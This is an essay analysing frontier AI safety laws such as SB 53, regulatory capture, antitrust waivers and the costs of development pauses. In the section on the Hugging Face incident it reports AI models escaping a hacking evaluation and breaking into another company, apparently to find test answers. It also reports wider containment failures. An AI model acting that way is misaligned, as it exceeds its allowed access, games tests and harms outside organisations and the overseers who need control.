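Most of the work that SB 53 requires predates the law. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all published safety frameworks before it took effect. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) dates the practice to 2023 and says that many frameworks describe similar methods, such as testing for dangerous capabilities. *OmniCompliance-100K* (2026), a dataset of legal rules, quotes the legislature's finding in SB 53 that major developers had already made frameworks "an industry best practice", though not all of them reported enough.

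This reduces the cost attributable to the law. If eight of the ten people in the example would have been doing the same work anyway, the law added $800,000, not $4 million. The law also restricts companies somewhat, because one that abandons a published commitment may now face a fine. But SB 53 lets a developer change its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. Even this modest limit may matter, because companies have retreated from earlier commitments. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that the Future of Life Institute found Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped promises to pause development at certain danger points.

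Nobody has published an official count of the companies covered. In May 2026 Epoch AI's database listed three models trained with more than 10^26 operations: xAI's Grok 3 and Grok 4, and OpenAI's GPT-4.5. On that basis, CSIS concluded that the state laws would cover only two developers. That is probably too few, since companies often keep their training compute secret and outsiders have to estimate it. The same database listed about 15 models between 10^25 and 10^26 operations, which only the EU's rules would cover.

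No state appears to have announced a fine under a frontier AI law, and no developer appears to have left California or withheld a model there because of SB 53. The federal export directive, not SB 53, took Fable 5 off the market for nearly three weeks in June.

The data on withheld models are better for Europe. GovAI's *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK* examined 375 releases by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026. Compared with the United States, the companies delayed or withheld 11% of them in the EU and 7% in the UK. Meta's rate in the EU was the highest, at about 26% of its releases.

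GovAI tentatively attributes 56 of the 68 delays and non-releases to regulation, so critics are right that European rules have kept models off the market. The main cause was data protection law, especially the rules on training with personal data, and GovAI found no strong evidence that the AI Act had caused any delay. In the first five months of 2026, the four companies did not delay or withhold any publicly released model in either market. But the study ended before the EU could enforce its rules on general-purpose models, so it cannot show how companies will behave when large fines are possible.

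Company filings may also show compliance costs. Anthropic's filing for its stock market listing, published in October 2026, warns investors that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", according to *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026). *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists ten main points from the filing. The list includes computing commitments of roughly $800 billion but not the cost of complying with safety laws. A compliance cost of $4 million would be 0.0005% of those commitments, so an investor would have little reason to ask about it.

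John Bailey supports this kind of law in an October 2026 report published by the American Enterprise Institute, calling mandatory transparency "the right starting point" for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can.

### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

SB 53 faced its first public test within six weeks of taking effect. In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that its chief executive, Sam Altman, said was the first to reach the "high" level of cybersecurity risk in the company's framework. *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI released the model without safeguards that its framework required at that level. Those safeguards are meant to stop a model from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities.

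OpenAI said it was confident it had complied. It read the framework as requiring the extra safeguards only when a model combines high cyber risk with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. OpenAI had found no such autonomy in GPT-5.3-Codex, based on its tests and the judgment of internal experts. The company conceded that the framework's wording was ambiguous and said it had tried to clarify it in the safety report released with the model.

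OpenAI also admitted that it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy and relied on indirect tests. The Midas Project replied that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model had already topped benchmarks of autonomous work, and that OpenAI should have resolved any ambiguity before the release. Nathan Calvin of Encode, another safety group, did not find the wording ambiguous. California's attorney general would not confirm or deny an investigation.

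Both readings may be defensible, and the law gives little help in choosing between them. It fines developers for breaking their own frameworks, but *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* had already warned that it was legally unclear what would count as a violation. Because of this uncertainty, a careful company may pay lawyers to examine every sentence of its framework, or may replace firm promises with vague ones that nobody can accuse it of breaking. If companies choose vague promises, they will spend less on complying with the law, but the law will be less useful.

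Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, thought the alleged violation was embarrassing because the law requires so little, "basically just adopt a voluntary safety plan of your choice" and be honest about it. Johnston wants strict enforcement, and his description is hard to reconcile with the warnings of crushing costs.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, with some of their safety filters switched off. The models escaped the test environment and broke into Hugging Face in more than 17,000 automated actions, apparently looking for the answers to the test. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion days before OpenAI connected it to the test.

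SB 53 is meant to give early warning of catastrophe, but it did not clearly require OpenAI to tell California that its frontier models had escaped its control and attacked another company during a safety evaluation. KQED explains that the reporting duty covers only incidents that kill or injure someone or cause catastrophic harm, and that the law excludes the kind of safety evaluation OpenAI was running. A prosecutor might dispute whether the exclusion applies, since OpenAI had asked its models to hack but not to attack another company.

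The public found out because Hugging Face detected the attack and both companies chose to disclose it. At the time, OpenAI and Anthropic were the only frontier developers that had publicly disclosed such containment failures, and there was no way to tell whether others had experienced them. Wiener, who wrote SB 53, told KQED that he still thought the law was strong but did not consider the work finished.

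A wider reporting duty would have cost OpenAI very little. California's reports need only the date of the incident, the reasons it qualifies, a short description, and whether it involved internal use of a model. An engineer and a lawyer could write one in a day. Critics who think the laws cost too much and critics who think they are too weak should be able to agree on the wider duty, because it was one of the cheapest requirements available.

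OpenAI faced heavier demands from states that had no frontier law, and it would have faced them even if SB 53 had been repealed. On 3 August the attorneys general of 15 states, including Texas, Florida and Pennsylvania, wrote to Altman that the company might have broken consumer protection and privacy laws. Their letter, published by the Iowa Attorney General (2026), asked OpenAI to preserve 11 categories of documents and to stop its advanced hacking tests until it could show that it ran them safely.

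California responded with proposals for a much stricter law. On 18 September Newsom ordered officials to recommend changes, and they did so two months later. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) cites "dozens of recent incidents" in which models escaped test environments and exploited weaknesses in outside systems. The report recommends state safety standards, compulsory independent testing, wider incident reporting, and powers to order an emergency shutdown and to cap recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor.

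These recommendations bring back much of what Newsom vetoed in 2024 and in places go further. The low costs of SB 53 do not indicate what these recommendations would cost. For example, independent testing throughout training could delay a model, while publishing a framework does not.

### Auditors under the White House accord

The six companies that signed the September 2026 accord with Trump will soon be paying for audits that no federal law requires. The accord originally contained four commitments and no dates. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, reports the deadlines that the White House published on 3 December:

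- By 31 December 2026, each company will form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls.
- By 31 January 2027, each will have minimum internal standards for those controls, and will aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance.

The companies are Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. Their commitments are voluntary. No date has been set for the auditors to finish, so a company could meet the December deadline by signing a contract.

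Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, sees a "giant loophole" in the accord and asks who will audit the auditors. She runs a firm that sells accredited AI assessments, so she would gain from a rule limiting the work to accredited firms, but the question is reasonable. A new California law, AB 1405, will require AI auditors to register and meet standards of independence, but the registry does not open until 2029, according to Moses (2026), in *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*. Another new law, SB 813, creates a voluntary system of approved auditors, and officials have until May 2027 to set the criteria. Neither law requires developers to have an audit.

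The accord will also make it harder to measure what Illinois's law costs. If OpenAI hires an auditor in December because of its promise to Trump, and the same auditor later does the evaluation that Illinois requires, OpenAI would have paid most of the auditor's fees even without the Illinois law. Opponents of the law could still count all of the fees as its cost, while supporters could count none of them.

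### When official reports begin

California's first official reports are due by 1 January 2027. The emergency services office will publish an anonymised summary of critical safety incidents, and the attorney general will report on what whistleblowers have disclosed. The state's technology department may also recommend new definitions of the developers and models that the law covers. The incident summary may be very short, because it does not have to include events like the one at Hugging Face.

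*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on carrying out SB 53, describes the law mainly as a way to gather evidence for later policy. Ziosi and colleagues want California to make sure it receives enough information about serious incidents. By that standard, a law that is cheap to comply with but produces little information would be a failure.

Developers do not have to disclose what they spent on compliance, in these reports or elsewhere, and those lobbying for or against the next bill have reasons to exaggerate or understate it. New York may provide the first hard numbers, because it will publish a list of registered large developers and must divide the cost of running its programme among them. This will show how many companies the state considers large and what each pays the regulator, but not what they spend on their own staff, lawyers and auditors.

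## Whether safety rules protect the leading companies

A frontier law like SB 53 costs a company with $50 billion in revenue almost nothing. Some critics think the largest developers support such laws because smaller rivals would find them harder to bear, and they call this regulatory capture. The economist George Stigler popularized the idea in 1971 by arguing that industries usually acquire regulation and shape it for their own benefit. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic Armageddon*, an opinion article, compares such capture to drug companies designing an approval process so costly that no generic drug could reach the market.

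Capture can happen even when everyone is honest about the danger. In 1983 another economist, Bruce Yandle, described a pattern he called "bootleggers and Baptists". Baptists wanted to ban Sunday alcohol sales for moral reasons, and bootleggers gained from the ban because it closed their legal competitors for a day. Marc Andreessen applied the idea to AI in June 2023, comparing people who fear extinction to the Baptists and AI executives to the bootleggers.

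In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) acknowledges that Anthropic's support for regulation has brought accusations of regulatory capture. He may sincerely fear AI and also run a company that would gain from the rules he proposes, so proof of his sincerity cannot answer the charge. More useful questions are how a rule would affect competitors and whether the leading companies have consistently sought rules that would hurt those competitors.

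### How a rule could keep rivals out

The simplest way safety rules could protect leading companies is through fixed costs. For example, a law might require developers to monitor their models during training. If a monitoring system costs every developer $5 million, it adds 1.3% to the cost of a $390 million training run and 50% to the cost of a $10 million run. If monitoring instead uses 2% of the computation, it adds about 2% to both, and the larger developer gains no advantage. A critic who makes this argument therefore needs evidence that the costs are mostly fixed and that the law applies to smaller companies.

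*OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that OpenAI's own safeguards took "substantial engineering work" and "meaningful compute". Darren Kimura, who runs AI Squared, a company specialising in AI control systems, predicted that making such safeguards mandatory could create a "moat" around established companies. That would happen only if the requirements applied to smaller developers.

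Licensing could do more damage, because a regulator can delay or refuse a newcomer's model while established companies go on selling theirs. A stalled application for a model at least as safe as those already approved would be evidence of this, but the United States has no licensing law, so no such application exists. If VandeHei's sources are right, the unpublished federal reviews have instead held back the leading companies' own models.

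A developer that helps write a technical standard can also choose safety tests that suit its own methods. To prove this, a critic would have to trace a requirement to a company and find a competitor that could not meet it for reasons unrelated to safety. SB 53 turned the leading developers' existing practice into a legal duty, but it lets each company write its own framework. Joint standards deserve more suspicion, because start-ups might have to follow rules they had no part in writing. In Lehane (2026), *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer proposed that frontier laboratories develop such standards together, "with or without government support".

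The best evidence that regulation can concentrate a technology market comes from European privacy law. In *Privacy and Market Concentration*, Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg (2023) tracked how more than 27,000 websites used outside services such as advertising and analytics. In the week after the EU began enforcing its data protection regulation in 2018, websites used 15% fewer of these services for European visitors. They were more likely to drop small suppliers, and concentration rose by 17%, mostly to the benefit of Google and Facebook. The overall effect had faded by the end of the year. The regulation applied to companies of every size, so it is a better guide to a frontier law without a size threshold than to SB 53, which has one.

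### OpenAI's positions from 2023 to 2026

On 16 May 2023 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, asked a Senate subcommittee for a new agency that would license AI development above a certain level of capability and could revoke licences. He also proposed safety standards and independent audits. He said the pressure should fall on companies like OpenAI and Google, and that he did not want to slow start-ups or open-source projects. Christina Montgomery of IBM, testifying beside him, preferred to regulate uses of AI through existing agencies.

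OpenAI had been less enthusiastic about rules in Europe. TIME reported in June 2023 that the company had urged EU officials in 2022 not to treat general-purpose systems such as GPT-3 as inherently high-risk.

In 2024 OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed SB 1047. Anthropic asked for amendments and then told Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. Elon Musk, who owned the developer xAI, supported the bill.

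OpenAI also lobbied against SB 53 in 2025. In a public letter, it warned Newsom that large firms could absorb compliance costs but "early-stage teams often cannot", which is the argument Kimura makes. The objection was weak because SB 53 exempts such teams from its heavier duties. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*, OpenAI supported the bill only after Newsom signed it. Anthropic endorsed it before he signed.

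OpenAI then began to support state laws, including the Illinois law that requires outside audits. Politico's *Inside the next phase of OpenAI's political strategy* describes a campaign for safety laws "that the industry can live with". The company calls the strategy "reverse federalism", in which states adopt similar rules and Congress later makes them national. In a blueprint published in June 2026, OpenAI proposed the laws of California, New York and Illinois as the model for national rules. In exchange, Congress would preempt state laws on frontier safety, as Mowshowitz notes in *OpenAI Offers A New Policy Blueprint*. Tech Jack Solutions, a technology website, reports that the blueprint would let a federal body evaluate models but not block them, whereas Altman's licensing agency could have blocked them.

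On 21 August, a month after its models hacked Hugging Face, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53 by requiring developers to monitor models during training and testing for conduct that could breach another organisation's security. On 9 September it asked Congress for compulsory national rules. Lehane wanted them to cover only "the handful of well-resourced laboratories" at the frontier and to avoid "entrenching incumbents". He admitted that OpenAI had previously declined to endorse some of the Californian bills it now supported, and attributed the change to a recent jump in AI capabilities.

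The table compares this sequence with three possible motives.

| OpenAI's position | Blocking rivals | Avoiding costly rules | Concern about danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asks for licences, 2023 | Fits | Fits poorly | Fits |
| Opposes SB 1047, 2024 | Fits poorly | Fits | Fits poorly |
| Lobbies against SB 53, 2025 | Fits poorly | Fits | Fits poorly |
| Supports compulsory audits in Illinois, 2026 | Fits partly | Fits partly | Fits |
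| Asks for stricter rules, August and September 2026 | Fits partly | Fits partly | Fits |

OpenAI's opposition to SB 1047 is especially hard to reconcile with a plan to block rivals. The bill's critics thought it would stop Meta from publishing powerful models that anyone could use without paying OpenAI. If OpenAI had wanted regulation to remove its competitors, it would have had a reason to support the bill.

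OpenAI's conduct looks more like that of a company that accepts rules close to its own practice and resists the rest. Altman's call for licences committed OpenAI to little, because there was no bill and he was mainly concerned with future systems. By August 2026 OpenAI was already strengthening its monitoring, so a legal duty would have required relatively little extra of it and made competitors do the same. A national law that preempted state laws on frontier AI would also have spared it from complying with several sets of rules.

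This explanation is compatible with genuine concern. The attack on Hugging Face gave OpenAI a good reason to think that a model could be dangerous before release. But the change was also convenient, as critics noticed. Nathan Calvin of Encode called OpenAI's account of its support for SB 53 "a little funny". Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, pointed out that less than a year earlier some companies now asking for regulation had been trying to overturn most state AI laws. OpenAI's new position will be properly tested only when it has to decide whether to support a rule that would delay one of its own products.

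Anthropic has been more consistent. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted in June that Amodei's call for compulsory testing would revive accusations that he wanted to lock in Anthropic's dominance. Dave Karpf's *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) observes that Anthropic was winning the AI race and preparing to go public when Amodei proposed a slowdown. That timing is a reason to examine the proposal carefully, but a wish to protect a lead cannot explain Amodei's whole record, because he also recommended regulation to the Senate in July 2023, when Anthropic was far behind OpenAI.

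### The request for an antitrust waiver

Amodei published his call for a slower pace on 12 September 2026. He asked the government to mediate talks between laboratories, or at least to grant "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind publicly agreed with his proposals the same day. Altman added that OpenAI did not need to wait for an antitrust exemption before starting work, according to *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026).

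American antitrust law generally lets a company decide by itself to slow down, but competitors who agree to slow down together face a difficulty because their agreement resembles one to limit output. In June, Felstead (2026) warned in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that the law might prevent a coordinated pause. Senators had also tried to add a narrow exemption for AI companies to the annual defence bill (Gold, 2026, *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*), so the idea was older than Amodei's essay.

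David Sacks, who was Trump's White House AI adviser until March and still chaired Trump's science and technology council, told Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down without an antitrust waiver. He wrote that they were the frontier and that the easiest way to avoid superintelligence was "for you to agree not to build it". He accused them of wanting to suspend antitrust law "so you can form a cartel", and rejected an approval process for models (Constantin, 2026, *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*). Sacks was right that each company could slow down alone, but an agreement between them not to build something would carry the legal risk that Amodei wanted to remove.

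Other officials were just as unsympathetic. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), said that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of AI companies seeking both new regulations and antitrust exemptions (Godoy, 2026, *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*). Senator Josh Hawley said there was "no world" in which he would grant an exemption. Trump, however, implied that regulation could hurt the companies rather than protect them when he wondered why they would ask for rules that could drive them "into oblivion and bankruptcy".

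A slowdown alone would be a poor way to protect the leaders. Suppose four companies are four months ahead of everyone else and stop improving their models for six months. If outsiders keep their pace, the four end up two months behind. They would keep their lead only if other rules held the outsiders back, so the combination Ferguson described is more worrying than the waiver alone. The leaders might still save money during the pause by spending less on development while charging subscribers the same price.

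Four subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, Musk's AI company, on 18 September. They allege that the companies illegally agreed to slow development, making paid subscriptions less valuable, and they want to represent subscribers nationwide. They do not object to companies slowing down individually or asking the government for rules. According to Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, the complaint relies on the companies' public statements. The complaint also cites the July statement in which senior employees of several laboratories acknowledged the competitive pressure not to slow down alone.

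Public agreement with an essay is weak evidence of an agreement to restrict products. Since a 2007 Supreme Court ruling, plaintiffs have had to allege more than similar behaviour by competitors. The harm is also hard to identify. Four days after the essay appeared, TechRadar's *AI companies are 'begging the government to regulate them' says JD Vance* noted that nobody involved had said which model would be released later because of it.

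By October the administration was calling the companies' bid for an exemption "moat-digging", according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. Law360 describes the exemption as broad, but Amodei had asked for a narrow waiver. Two laboratories could use a narrow waiver to compare ways of containing a model, while a broad exemption might let them agree on release dates.

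In November the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) asked a group of antitrust experts whether companies needed special protection. Most opposed an exemption but thought guidance would help. A company can already ask the Justice Department or the FTC to review a planned collaboration. One expert, who wanted prompt answers to such requests, also warned that industries had a long history of setting anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. Another preferred government regulation of frontier models, because the developers had shown that they lacked the right incentives. The Chamber represents businesses and chose the contributors, so their answers are not a survey of the profession, but they are also unlikely to reflect hostility to companies.

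One expert cited a 1978 Supreme Court case, *National Society of Professional Engineers*. The society had forbidden its members to discuss prices before a client chose an engineer, arguing that price competition would lead to unsafe buildings. The court ruled that the danger of competition itself was not a defence. By that reasoning, AI companies could not justify an agreement to slow down just by arguing that competition makes AI dangerous. They would have more room to share safety research or develop a testing method together. In *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, the antitrust lawyer Miller also finds that existing law leaves more room for joint safety work than the dispute suggests.

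### Exemptions, approvals and liability

A revenue threshold protects most small companies from the cost of a disclosure law. Lawfare notes that Amodei has repeatedly asked legislators to reduce the burden on companies not at the frontier, and OpenAI now makes the same request. That request is inconsistent with wanting to use paperwork to drive start-ups out of business.

Approval regimes are more dangerous to competition, even with an exemption for small developers. A newcomer would need approval as soon as its model became good enough to threaten the leaders. Suppose it borrows $400 million at 12% a year to train that model, then waits 90 days for a decision. It would owe about $12 million in interest for that period, with nothing to sell. An established company might wait just as long for approval of its next model, but it would still have income from its last one.

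Sacks made a similar objection in August, when he called Amodei's proposal "a DMV for AI", after the American offices that issue driving licences. Fortune (2026) reports that he predicted long queues for testing and a disadvantage against China. Legislators could reduce the delay by publishing the tests in advance, paying for them with public money and setting a deadline for completing them. Approving models automatically after the deadline would protect newcomers best, but it would also let through any dangerous model that testers had not finished examining.

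A Washington Examiner article argues that Amodei's testing proposal would restrict open models in particular. That is plausible, because evaluators cannot rely on filters that users can remove. But the same test could block Anthropic's own models, so it would be a risky way for the company to get rid of competitors.

Sacks would rather rely on product liability, which makes companies pay for damage their products cause. A start-up would not have to wait for permission, but liability also affects companies unequally. If a start-up with $20 million in assets caused $500 million of damage, its victims could recover at most 4% of their losses from it. A large company could lose the full amount, so it would have a stronger reason to be careful. Compulsory insurance would narrow the gap but add to the start-up's costs. From 9 December 2026, Europe will apply a stricter form of liability that treats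 standalone software as a product and does not require injured people to prove negligence.

### Whether concentration followed the rules

The AI market was becoming more concentrated in one respect before any American state law on frontier models took effect. Menlo Ventures, an investor in Anthropic, estimated companies' shares of business spending on language models in a December 2025 report:

| Company | 2023 | 2025 |
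|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 50% | 27% |
| Anthropic | 12% | 40% |
| Google | 7% | 21% |
| All others | 31% | 12% |

The three companies' combined share rose from 69% to 88%, but OpenAI, which had been the clear leader, lost almost half its share, and Anthropic overtook it. SB 53 did not take effect until January 2026. Biden's reporting duty had applied for about a year, but it amounted to a survey and is very unlikely to have moved billions of dollars between developers.

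New developers also reached the frontier during this period. Musk founded xAI in March 2023, two months before Altman's testimony, and it trained two of the three models that Epoch AI listed above 10^26 operations. It was able to do so because investors gave it billions of dollars for chips. At 2024 prices, a training run at that threshold cost nearly a hundred times the hypothetical compliance budget in the previous section, so compute is the larger obstacle for an American newcomer.

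Control of computing power can also give one company power over another. In October 2025 ChatGPT subscribers sued Microsoft, alleging that it had used an exclusive cloud contract to restrict OpenAI's supply of computing power and keep prices high (Scarcella, 2025, *AI users sue Microsoft in antitrust class action over OpenAI deal*). The *Bryant et al v Microsoft Corporation complaint* (2025) alleges that ChatGPT's prices reached 100 to 200 times those of competitors for the same amount of text. If these claims, made by people seeking damages, are correct, a private contract raised prices for years and safety law played no part.

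Open models also compete with the leading companies. Kimi K3, for example, comes from Moonshot AI, a Chinese company founded in 2023. American disclosure laws did not stop Moonshot, and they do little to protect Anthropic or OpenAI from models that customers can download. A ban on Chinese models would protect them much more directly, but Anthropic opposed one and OpenAI signed the letter defending open weights.

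None of this shows that future rules will be harmless. The state laws are new, and their thresholds exempt most of the companies they might otherwise harm. A licensing law could have a different effect, particularly if chips became cheap enough for many more companies to reach the frontier. Compliance would then be a larger share of the cost of entering the market.

### When a rule that helps incumbents is still justified

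Aircraft makers must prove that a new aeroplane is safe, which makes it hard to start an aircraft company, but few passengers would give up that requirement to get more competition. Kimura similarly said that OpenAI's proposals might both give the company an advantage and be necessary. An advantage for existing companies is a good reason to reject a rule when the rule adds little safety, or when another rule would provide the same safety with less harm to newcomers. Wider incident reporting is easy to justify by this standard. Requiring approval before release needs much better evidence, because it can keep a competitor out altogether.

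Some critics accept that companies are trying to shape the rules and therefore want stronger government. Noah (2026), in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, thinks the country needs regulation but should not let Anthropic and OpenAI design it. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request for an antitrust exemption "a ruse" and propose a structure for safety talks instead. Lina Khan, who chaired the FTC under Biden, called self-regulation by large technology companies "a proven failure" and urged Congress to act (ABC News, *Former FTC Chair Khan dismisses 'constitution' signed by AI leaders to self-police*, 2026). Sacks is similarly suspicious of the companies but opposes any approval regime.

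The people who make the accusation can have as much at stake as those they accuse. Andreessen's firm invests in AI start-ups and has spent heavily to keep regulation light. Sacks co-founded an investment firm, Craft Ventures. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, complained in June 2025 that Amodei thought AI was so frightening that only Anthropic should build it. Nvidia sells more chips when more companies train large models and none of them slows down. It would also be regulatory capture if investors and chip makers persuaded Congress to reject safety rules for their own profit.

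## The cost of pauses and delays

Compliance costs fall mainly on developers. A pause or delay also harms the people who would have used the new models, and some critics think this is the greatest harm that policy aimed at catastrophic risk could do. How much harm it does depends on what stops and for how long. A general pause stops everyone from training more capable models. A waiting period blocks one step, such as using a new model for AI research, while other work continues. A review period delays the release of a finished model while somebody tests it. A company can also halt its own work.

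| Type of delay | Main example | Has it happened? |
|---|---|---|
| General pause | March 2023 proposal for six months without training models more powerful than GPT-4 | No |
| Waiting period before one step | November 2026 proposal for 60 to 90 days before a new model helps to build the next | Only as a 14-day rule that Anthropic set for itself |
| Review before release | Up to 30 days of government testing under Trump's June 2026 order | Yes, officially voluntary |
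| A company's own halt | OpenAI's two-week stop to some training in summer 2026 | Yes, at OpenAI and Anthropic |

### Calls to pause or slow down

In an open letter published in March 2023, the Future of Life Institute asked all laboratories to stop training models more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. OpenAI had released GPT-4 about a week earlier. If the laboratories refused, the institute wanted governments to impose a moratorium.

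No major developer announced a pause. Over the next six months, Google released PaLM 2 and began training Gemini, Anthropic released Claude 2, and Meta released Llama 2. Elon Musk, who had signed the letter, publicly launched xAI in July. OpenAI came closest to doing what the letter asked, but apparently not because of it. Altman said in April that the company was not training GPT-5 and would not for some time. It continued to improve GPT-4 and sell products built on it. The letter therefore provides no evidence about what harm a six-month pause would cause.

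Amodei thinks a pause would have made little sense in 2023, because developers would not have known how to use the extra time. Models then could not act coherently in the world or deceive anyone to a significant degree, so he compares studying their alignment to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He thinks current models can teach researchers a great deal.

The next large appeal came from employees of the leading laboratories, who published "Pacing the Frontier" on 28 July 2026. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, describes the statement as a request for help in building tools to slow AI development if that ever becomes necessary. It asked the US government to support an international effort to develop these tools. Mowshowitz points out in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace* that the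 signers wanted to prepare for a slowdown and did not ask for an immediate one.

In September, Amodei proposed that outside evaluators work inside every frontier company, that companies in democracies agree on limits to the rate of progress, and that governments then seek an agreement with authoritarian states. He thought an extra year or two before models reached critical levels of ability could greatly reduce the risk if developers used the time for alignment research.

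Trump rejected the idea the next day, saying that the warnings were exaggerated and that "whoever wins AI, wins" (MPR News, *Trump downplays calls for AI slowdown*, 2026). House Speaker Mike Johnson opposed a moratorium because he thought China would overtake the United States. Garekar (2026), in *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*, described Congress as divided and inactive on AI regulation.

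*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 2026) outlines a law that would include a waiting period. After training a significantly more capable model, a developer would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to improve future frontier models, and a qualified agency could extend the wait. Amodei wants to prevent recursive self-improvement that happens without human intervention or understanding.

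Amodei also called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". In June, his company, Anthropic, proposed a globally coordinated agreement to pause temporarily or at least slow down, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). The two positions are hard to reconcile, although the proposal depended on international agreement, which nobody has reached.

### What a delay could cost

Amodei himself gives a strong reason to hurry. He thinks AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. If a new generation of models led to treatments that prevent a million deaths a year, and a 75-day wait delayed those treatments by 75 days, about 205,000 people would die who would otherwise have lived.

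Most economic benefits are easier to postpone. If a model designs a better battery worth $500 billion to the world, and the design arrives 75 days late, the world still gets the battery. At an interest rate of 5% a year, the delay costs about $5 billion, or 1% of the battery's value. But when a benefit arrives continuously, a delay permanently loses part of it. If a model would save businesses $500 billion every year, they cannot later recover the savings they miss during the 75 days.

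People and organisations also continue to adopt existing models during a pause. A hospital that has not yet adopted last year's model loses little if next year's is late. In their May essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Kapoor and Narayanan describe many factors that delay the economic effects of a new AI ability, such as the time companies need to build products and reorganise work. They oppose drastic restrictions for other reasons, but if they are right about slow adoption, a short delay in frontier development does less harm than its critics fear. It does more harm to users who adopt new models immediately, such as programmers and research laboratories.

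A delay could also let rivals catch up. A rule that applied to every American company would not change their positions relative to one another, but it would help any Chinese developer that kept working. According to Mowshowitz's summary in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), Amodei replies that the United States has other ways to restrain China and enough of a lead to take reasonable precautions. That argument is more persuasive for a delay of 75 days than for one of two years, especially if rivals are only months behind, as Kapoor and Narayanan think.

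Another worry is a hardware overhang, a stock of unused computing power that builds up during a pause and allows a sudden jump afterwards. Suppose the computation available for the largest training run doubles every six months. After a one-year pause, developers could go straight to a run four times as large, without the intermediate models that might have revealed problems on a smaller scale. Better training methods could accumulate in the same way. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, a LessWrong post by annawang (2026), therefore proposes letting training continue during a waiting period. A developer would file a hash of each version of a model with an auditor, then use that version only for safety testing for a fixed number of days. The period would start at ten days and possibly rise to 90.

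Some opponents of a pause fear that progress would not recover afterward, which is the reverse of an overhang. *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump* (wolajacy, 2026) argues that recent progress depends on a rapid rise in investment, that a pause would frighten investors, and that restarting would be difficult. On this view, the main harm is that humanity might never build superintelligence, which the post describes as worse than even a moderate risk of extinction. But if investors stopped buying chips, there would be much less unused hardware to cause a jump later, so a single pause could not produce both the stall and the overhang in full.

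Investors have so far tolerated short halts. On 30 November, the day Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed training its next model, the company's shares were up about 8% in early trading, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). Shares rise for many reasons, and a few weeks' delay at one company is a poor guide to how investors would react to a general pause.

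### A break-even calculation

In a simple calculation, a delay breaks even if it cuts the probability of catastrophe by the cost of the delay divided by *L*, the value a catastrophe would destroy. The cost of the delay is *V* × *d* / 365, where *V* is the yearly value of the new capability and *d* is the number of days lost.

If the new capability is worth $500 billion a year and arrives 75 days late, the middle of Amodei's range, the delay costs about $103 billion. If a catastrophe would destroy $1,000 trillion, the delay breaks even if it cuts the risk by about 0.01 percentage points, or roughly one chance in 10,000.

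A loss of $1,000 trillion is less than nine years of world output, or about $120,000 for each person alive. That is low for extinction, since American regulators typically value preventing one death at more than $10 million, but far too high for most other disasters. The table changes one input at a time.

| Change to the example | Cost of the delay | Cut in risk needed, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
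| None | $103 billion | 0.01 |
| New capability worth $5 trillion a year | $1.03 trillion | 0.1 |
| Delay of 14 days | $19 billion | 0.002 |
| Delay of one year | $500 billion | 0.05 |
| Loss of $80,000 trillion (8 billion lives at $10 million each) | $103 billion | 0.00013 |
| Loss of $10 trillion | $103 billion | 1 |
| Loss of $500 billion | $103 billion | 21 |

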